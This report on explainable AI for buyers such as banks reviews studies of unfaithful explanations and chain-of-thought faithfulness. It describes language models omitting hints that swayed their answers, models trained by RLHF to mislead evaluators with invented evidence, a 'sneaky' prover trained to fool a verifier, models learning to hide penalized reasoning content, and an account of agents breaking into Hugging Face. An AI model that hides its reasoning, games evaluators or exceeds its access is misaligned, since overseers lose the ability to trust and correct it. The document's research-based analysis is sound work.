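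In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that they often gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Practitioners tended to settle these conflicts by personal rules of thumb. Such conflicts let a bank pick the list of reasons it likes best, though they don't prove that every explanation is false, since two methods may measure slightly different things.

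### Explaining a model that knows nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised the test of replacing a model's settings with random ones. They applied it to methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a neural network to its answer.

The researchers randomized a trained network one layer at a time, starting with the last, and redrew the highlighted picture after each step. By the end, the network could no longer recognize anything.

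Some methods passed this test. Others, including guided backpropagation, still produced much the same picture, which mainly traced the outlines of objects. A person could be convinced that the outline of a bird explained why a network had answered "bird", even though the method produced a similar outline for a network that could not recognize birds.

In a second test, the researchers trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "teapot". The network could memorize these labels but couldn't learn from them what a dog looks like. If a method gives similar explanations for this network and a properly trained one, its explanations don't show what the properly trained network learned.

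An explanation method should pass these tests, but passing isn't enough, because an explanation can change when the model changes and still describe it badly. The results also come from 2018 networks that are now out of date, so they don't show which methods are faithful for current models. The tests are still useful because a buyer can repeat them on a new system.

Even when a heat map is faithful, the reader must guess why the highlighted area mattered. Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile (2025), in *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship*, cite concerns that people pick out the parts of these maps that confirm what they already thought. They add that researchers have not properly tested whether most explanation methods work.

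### Placebo explanations

Psychologists call an explanation placebic if it has the form of a reason but carries no information. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) traces the idea to Ellen Langer and colleagues. In their best-known experiment, from 1978, a researcher asked to go ahead of someone using a photocopier. For five copies, 60 percent of people agreed when given no reason, 93 percent when the reason was "because I have to make copies", and 94 percent when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. For 20 copies, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason. People seem to have considered the reason more carefully when the favour was bigger, so buyers of an expensive system might also look harder at its explanations.

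In the puzzle experiment described in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people were about as satisfied with placebo explanations from software as with useful ones, although those who got the useful ones scored significantly higher. A satisfaction survey may therefore not identify the explanations that help people. The placebo explanations were not significantly more satisfying than no explanation.

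In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used two language models as stand-ins for human readers. The models judged forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, sometimes with a written explanation based on SHAP. In one task, they estimated the size of the forecast's error and were right 41.7 percent of the time with the SHAP figures and general accuracy statistics, and 39.2 percent when they also had the written explanation.

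The explanations did not improve the accuracy of the two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in any of the five tasks, though they raised the models' stated confidence. A placebo test indicated that any text raised confidence, regardless of content. The explanations also seemed to make the models worse at flagging unreliable forecasts based on unusual data. This is weak evidence about people, and both models are well behind current ones. But a bank could cheaply repeat the experiment with its own employees.

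The effect of explanations on trust varies. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that adding an explanation raised trust scores, whether the explanation was rules, a picture or ordinary language. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations did not raise trust, and people distrusted a classifier that was right only 3 percent of the time, whatever explanation came with it. People can evidently ignore an explanation when they see a system fail constantly, but a bank is unlikely to consider buying such an inaccurate system.

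### Trust in a misleading explanation

Explanations can also be made to hide what a model does. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) measured how this affects trust, using a model that predicted whether defendants were too risky to release on bail. The model used race and gender, which law students had unanimously said it should leave out. The researchers then asked 41 of the students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

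Only 9.1 percent of those who saw the actual model said yes, compared with 88 percent of those who saw a misleading explanation of it. Judging by their comments, the students mostly looked for race and gender. That was important to check, but they had no way of knowing that the explanation was misleading.

Each student saw either the model or one of three explanations, so each group had only about ten people. The exact percentages could easily change in a larger study, but the gap is too large to dismiss as chance. In a follow-up, six other students could explore different explanations of the model, and only one trusted it. Six people are too few to prove that exploring explanations protects buyers, but the result is a reason to let buyers ask their own questions instead of reading a supplier's summary.

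### What buyers can see

At a demonstration, buyers can judge how convincing an explanation is much more easily than how faithful it is. Suppliers with convincing explanations can therefore outsell suppliers with faithful ones, even if every buyer wants the truth and no supplier intends to deceive.

Suppose two suppliers offer equally accurate models to 100 banks. One supplier's explanations are more faithful, but 70 of the banks find the other's more convincing. If no bank tests the explanations, the less faithful supplier makes 70 sales. If 30 randomly chosen banks test them and buy from the more faithful supplier, while the other 70 split as before, the more faithful supplier makes 30 + 0.3 × 70 = 51 sales. A minority of careful buyers can therefore change which supplier sells more, especially if they publish their results.

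The argument is weaker if faithful explanations also tend to be more convincing, but sometimes they are less convincing. The students who saw the actual bail model rejected it, and people relied less on a sound demand forecast when they learned that it was a simple average. A faithful explanation of a flawed model is especially unhelpful in a sales meeting because it reveals the flaw.

The bail study comes closest to direct evidence because its student participants said whether they would deploy the model. But they were not buying anything and had no competing product to consider. Participants in the lemonade experiment did put a price on advice, and they offered more when it came with a sentence that explained almost nothing, though the sums were a few cents.

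Evidence from inside organizations is also indirect. Some organizations had experts approve explanations before users saw them, which selects for plausibility, but they did this after they already had a model. British financial firms told regulators that they relied heavily on suppliers' assurances about safety. This shows that suppliers could sell unfaithful explanations, but it isn't evidence that they do.

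None of these studies followed a real tender in which a supplier with a convincing but unfaithful explanation beat one with a faithful explanation. The claim that markets reward apparent auditability is therefore an inference from how individuals respond to explanations and from how little many buyers can check. Researchers could test it directly by collecting competing bids, measuring how faithful each supplier's explanations are, and seeing which bids win.

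### Models that are their own explanation

Rudin's solution is to replace post-hoc explanations with interpretable models, in which the calculation that people read is the one that produces the output. If a points score adds 12 points for late payments, a loan officer who reports those 12 points has described the model correctly. The supplier also has no separate explanation that it could make more flattering for its own benefit.

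Publishing the formula is a strong answer to the worry about faithfulness, provided that the system in use follows it, which a buyer can check by recalculating a sample of scores. People can still invent false explanations for the data that go into the formula. The allocators at Tapestry could see exactly how their model averaged past sales, but they made up reasons for the sales themselves.

Rudin's answer, to use readable models, does less to help reviewers catch errors. People who saw the apartment formula still missed its mistakes, even though it was completely faithful. Her answer also doesn't help much where no readable model performs well, as in finding tumours in scans. A hospital that buys an opaque model for that purpose needs other ways to check both the model and its explanations.

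### Tests before buying

A bank can start testing an explanation by changing the facts in an application and running the model again. Suppose the explanation attributes 12 points of an applicant's risk to late payments and 3 to the age of their accounts. If removing the late payments lowers the risk by only 2 points, while making the accounts older lowers it by 9, the explanation is suspect. A single mismatch may occur because several facts act together, so the bank should repeat the test on many applications. Showing that a simple explanation reproduces the model's predictions is not enough, because Rudin's imitation of a rearrest model could do that while giving a false reason.

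The bank can also ask the supplier to test the explanation on a model with a known fault. The supplier trains a copy of the model on records in which every default comes with some irrelevant detail, such as an odd file number. The bank first confirms that the copy relies on this detail, and the explanation should then cite it. If it cites late payments instead, the explanation can miss a serious fault. Randomizing the model's settings, as Adebayo and colleagues did, would show whether the explanation depends at all on what the model has learned.

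The bank can test whether explanations help its loan officers by giving them old applications whose outcomes it knows. It could randomly assign officers to see the real explanation, a placebo explanation or only the prediction, then count both the model's mistakes they catch and the correct predictions they overturn. Some applications should be unlike those the model was trained on, because false reassurance could do the most harm there. Officers' ratings of the explanations would be a poor substitute for these counts.

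The trial has to include enough mistakes to estimate the catch rate precisely. If officers catch two-thirds of 50 independent mistakes, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 54 to 80 percent. With 200 mistakes, the margin falls to about 6.5 points. A model that is wrong 10 percent of the time makes 200 mistakes in about 2,000 applications, so the bank may want to include known mistakes at a higher rate than officers would normally see. It would then have to allow for officers becoming more suspicious than usual.

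A supplier can let a bank resubmit altered applications without handing over the model. Randomizing the model's settings requires full access, which the supplier may refuse or grant only to an independent tester. The trial with loan officers doesn't require access to the model's code, so a bank can run it even if the supplier keeps the model's workings secret.

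## Language models that show their reasoning

Large language models write their own explanations, which may not show how they reached their answers. If a bank asks one what it would cost to refurbish a branch, the model might write that flooring will cost £20,000, wiring £15,000 and counters £25,000, then answer £60,000. A manager can check each price and the sum, as with a decomposable estimate. But the total in a decomposable estimate comes from the parts, while a language model may get £60,000 from a general resemblance to projects in its training data, then write prices that fit.

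### How a model writes its reasoning

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it runs all the text so far through its network to get a probability for every possible next token, then picks one and adds it to the text. In a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its final answer. These steps make it more accurate, especially in mathematics, because it can use them when computing later tokens.

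Developers improve these chains of reasoning by rewarding the ones that end in correct answers, as Du, Hoyle and colleagues explain in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). The reward depends on the answer, not on whether the steps describe what the network calculated.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may have settled on £60,000 before it writes any prices. It may need the extra passes to work out the total, while the words it writes describe something else. Or its exact choice of words may carry information that an ordinary reader can't see.

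No single test catches all of these faults. A tester can change the price of wiring from £15,000 to £45,000 and let the model continue from there. If it still answers £60,000, the written prices did not determine the total. The tester can also reword the steps without changing their meaning and see whether the answers get worse. Tamera Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning of Claude models in similar ways in 2023 and found that how much the reasoning influenced the answer varied substantially from task to task, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026).

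### Adding a hint and looking for it

Another test checks whether a model's written reasoning mentions something known to have changed its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues ran this test in 2023 by adding misleading cues to questions, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The cues swayed the models' answers, but the reasoning did not mention them.

Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment in 2025 with two reasoning models. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation isn't a reason for a buyer to trust a model more.

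Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Choose one of the wrong options at random, say C, and ask again with a hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes from B to C, count it as influenced by the hint. Otherwise, leave it out.
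4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges that the answer depended on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is then

influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers.

Across 498 questions and several kinds of hint, 10,276 answers counted as influenced, and the overall rate was 69.7 percent. It ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did little to predict it. The kind of hint also mattered:

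| Hint | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|
| Answer from a stolen answer key | 79.4% |
| Answer that the grading software expects | 77.7% |
| Answer in data attached to the question | 69.9% |
| Opinion of an expert | 53.9% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |

Bank staff are more likely to mention a colleague's opinion or an earlier decision than a stolen answer key, so the lower rates are more relevant to a bank. A bank could run the test itself by adding "the branch manager thinks this applicant is reliable" to old applications. Whenever the recommendation changed, the bank would check whether the stated reasons mentioned the manager.

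The exact rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, almost twice its score in Chen's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and that the model may have changed since. Scoring the same answers a second way raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68.3 to 98.9 percent, so a supplier could report a flattering rate by choosing a favorable method, without falsifying any results.

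Random variation may also make the rates too low. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Some answers that changed to C might have changed without the hint, and in those cases reasoning that didn't mention the hint would be truthful.

Many users see only the final answer, which is less informative than the reasoning. In Young's rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6 percent of the answers did. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4 percent of cases where the hint influenced the model, it appeared only in the reasoning, and in 11.8 percent it appeared in neither place. Someone reading only the answers would have learned of the hint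 in about a third of these cases.

All 12 models are older than the current leaders, for which comparable figures are harder to find. Davies and Bearman say that Anthropic's recent reports on its models still record unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in the more powerful models. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was less faithful in some scenarios than an earlier model's. No leading developer publishes results from a full set of faithfulness tests.

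### Can the explanation predict the next answer?

The hint test counts failures, so it can't show how much people learn from an explanation when it works. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured that for 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is

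gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

The gain is the share of prediction mistakes that the explanation removes, so an increase in accuracy from 80 to 84 percent is a gain of 20 percent. The 18 models had gains of 11 to 37 percent. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger.

But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and its explanation cited the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve into the men.

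These explanations are clearly better than none, but an explanation can help predict a model's answers without showing how the model reached them, as Rudin's imitation of a rearrest model illustrates. Language models also made the predictions, so loan officers might learn more or less from the same text.

### When the model has to write things down

Giving a model the answer in a hint may make its reasoning look less faithful than it usually is, because the model no longer has to work anything out. Du and colleagues report that Scott Emmons and colleagues, among others, found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it. For example, a model that can't multiply two six-digit numbers in a single pass has to write down partial results and use them later, so changing one of them should change the answer.

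Du and colleagues provide some support for this by measuring how much each step matters. They cut a chain of thought off at each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They defined a step's importance as how much including it changed that share. In one geometry problem, the model began two steps by suspecting a mistake. The first step didn't change the share, but in the second the model found a wrong sign in a coordinate, and the share rose from about 52 to 94 percent.

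Nearly every reasoning chain on hard competition problems contained at least one important step, but fewer did on easier problems. In a separate test on moral judgments, 58 percent of chains had an important step when the question contained no hint, compared with 15 percent when it suggested an answer. Hints therefore seem to cause some of the reasoning without important steps that the hint test detects.

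Even when some steps matter, an auditor may not be able to tell which ones to check. Only about 2 percent of steps in the reasoning chains were important, and language models that read the chains were poor at finding them. After special training, the models reached at best about half of the achievable score on chains with wrong answers, and much less on chains with right ones.

These experiments used small models, so they are only indirect evidence about the models most firms buy. A step can also be necessary but not count as important. If a model always calculates a subtotal correctly, cutting off the chain just before the subtotal makes no difference, because the model calculates it again.

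The argument from necessity also covers fewer tasks as models improve. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra can complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and that the reasoning it does write is substantially harder to monitor than before. Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning harder to monitor than that of past models but still legible. According to Davies and Bearman, media reports suggested that Astra's design lets it reason more inside the network before it writes, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

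### Training a model to be easy to check

Reasoning steps can be useful even if they are unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. A mathematical proof is right or wrong no matter how somebody thought of it, so a reader can check it without knowing that. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) use "legibility" to mean how easily reasoning can be checked, and measure how much it reduces accuracy.

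In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on solutions produced after less training.

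The researchers then trained the model in a game with a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The large model earned rewards for solutions that the verifier accepted, but they had to be correct when it played the helpful role and incorrect when it played the "sneaky" role. The verifier then trained on those deceptive solutions as well, which made it harder to fool in the next round.

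By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful solutions as well as they had judged the original model's. But the model's accuracy had improved only half as much as it did when training rewarded correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at about 60 and 80 percent.

Over 1,000 problems, the legible model would therefore make 400 mistakes and the more accurate one 200. If reviewers corrected none of the more accurate model's mistakes, they would have to correct half of the legible model's, without overturning any right answers, for the legible model to match the more accurate one. After spotting a mistake, somebody would also have to find the right answer.

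Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated how much legibility reduces accuracy, because they had required the model's own working to be legible. They suggested having one model solve the problem in any way and a second rewrite the solution for readers. When Kim and Lee tried this, the solver was correct 57.0 percent of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9 percent. A model trained with a method close to the original was correct only 22.3 percent of the time.

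This suggests that solutions can be made more legible with little loss of accuracy, but the evidence is preliminary. Kim and Lee used a weak model from 2023 and didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. Their version of the original method also didn't include any reasoning before the proof, which may have made the method look worse.

A rewritten solution is a post-hoc explanation. Kim and Lee call it faithful if it reaches the same answer as the solver, whether or not it describes how the solver got there. That standard is good enough for a school mathematics problem but not for an American lender, which has to tell a refused applicant the reasons it actually used.

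### Training on people's approval

Most developers also train their models on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes answers more correct or only more convincing.

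In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a computer program and students with programming experience had ten minutes to check it. The researchers paid more for correct judgments. They trained one version of the reading model on ratings of similar arguments and another on the general preferences of chatbot users.

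| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors before training | Errors after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models hardly became more accurate. In the first reading test, evaluators did worse than chance. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed evaluators' tests without being fully correct.

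Nobody had set out to produce misleading answers. But as in the selection argument about suppliers, training favors convincing explanations if nobody can check which ones are right. Both models were small and are now old, however, and evaluators with more time might have caught more mistakes.

Kirchner and colleagues saw a similar effect when they rewarded a model only for convincing their small verifier. In early rounds, the model's accuracy eventually fell below 20 percent. Retraining the verifier on the resulting mistakes generally made it harder to fool, but the researchers found no clear evidence that this made solutions easier for people to judge. Davies and Bearman cite more recent work showing that penalizing particular content in a chain of thought can teach a model to leave it out while behaving as before. Training reasoning to look good may therefore make it less useful to an auditor.

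### Supervising the steps instead of the result

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organization Ought (2022) argue for building AI from steps that people understand and supervise separately, rather than training a whole system on its results. A company's AI advisor trained on results would learn which product launches had made money, while one trained on process would learn from decisions that a manager had examined the case for and approved in advance.

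Their first reason is that results are often unavailable. Nobody can train a model on the 30-year consequences of a policy adopted today, but people can judge whether an analysis of the policy uses relevant studies and weighs them sensibly. Their second reason is that a capable system trained on a measure of success may learn to raise the measure without achieving what people wanted. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes that the idea has also been called MONA, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", since 2025.

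Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training on results nearly always does better on any single measure. Developers of image and language software replaced their early structured systems with networks trained as a whole, which performed much better. Once developers adjust every part to improve the final score, the parts no longer have separate meanings that anyone can check.

Some evidence suggests that the process-based approach needn't be less accurate. Young cites research by Hunter Lightman and colleagues in which supervising each step of a mathematical solution worked better than supervising only the answer, though having people judge every step was expensive. Approving each step also doesn't prevent the problem that Wen and colleagues found, since people may approve steps that merely sound right. Stuhlmüller and Byun's best answer is that small steps are easier to judge than a whole argument.

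Qing Lyu and colleagues built a system that is partly interpretable by design. A language model translates a question into a short computer program, and running the program produces the answer. For the refurbishment, the program would add the three prices, so the total would have to be their sum. An auditor could read the program but couldn't see how the model chose £15,000 for the wiring. Young adds that the method doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can turn into a program.

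Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that if early advanced AI causes trouble, people will switch to process-based systems, whose steps are easier to supervise, for the most important uses. They expect this only if process-based systems are good enough by then to be a realistic option. They also think laws could push buyers in that direction. Their prediction therefore doesn't imply that buyers would give up much accuracy.

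A security breach alone has not so far led OpenAI to favor models whose reasoning is easier to monitor. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI thinks it would probably have caught this if it had been monitoring their reasoning. Two months later, it released Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor. The developer made this decision, so it doesn't show what customers would have chosen if offered an equally capable process-based system.

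### Do buyers want to see the steps?

Developers can give customers the raw reasoning, a summary or only the answer. Davies and Bearman give as reasons for withholding the raw reasoning that competitors could train their own models on it and that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer leaves out. They propose showing the raw reasoning to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. Some developers have already shared it with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Such access would help outside auditors, but a customer such as a bank would still have to trust their conclusions.

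A summary is easier to read, but it adds another chance for error. It may leave out the one line that mentioned the branch manager, and even an accurate summary may be of unfaithful reasoning. A bank that wants the full text can use an open-weight model that displays it, as the models in the hint tests did. It would then have to compare that model's accuracy with that of models that hide their reasoning.

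Asking a language model to explain itself can also reduce its accuracy, as it did in studies cited by *From Plausible to Actionable*. A buyer can measure the loss of accuracy by running the same cases with and without the request for an explanation.

More evidence exists about what developers sell than about what buyers would choose. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI announced that the model would reach all paying ChatGPT users within days and reported that it scored 98 percent on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. OpenAI warned at the same time that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Davies and Bearman conclude that damage to a developer's reputation may not be enough to keep reasoning easy to monitor. OpenAI evidently expected customers to accept the change, but it didn't offer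 them an equally capable version with clearer reasoning.

The survey by Keswani and colleagues can't show how much accuracy a firm would give up to see a language model's steps, because its options were all equally accurate. The British figures on foundation models and the behaviour of Astra's customers can't show this either. OpenAI hadn't shown those customers the raw reasoning of its earlier commercial models, so they could hardly notice that the new model's reasoning was harder to follow.
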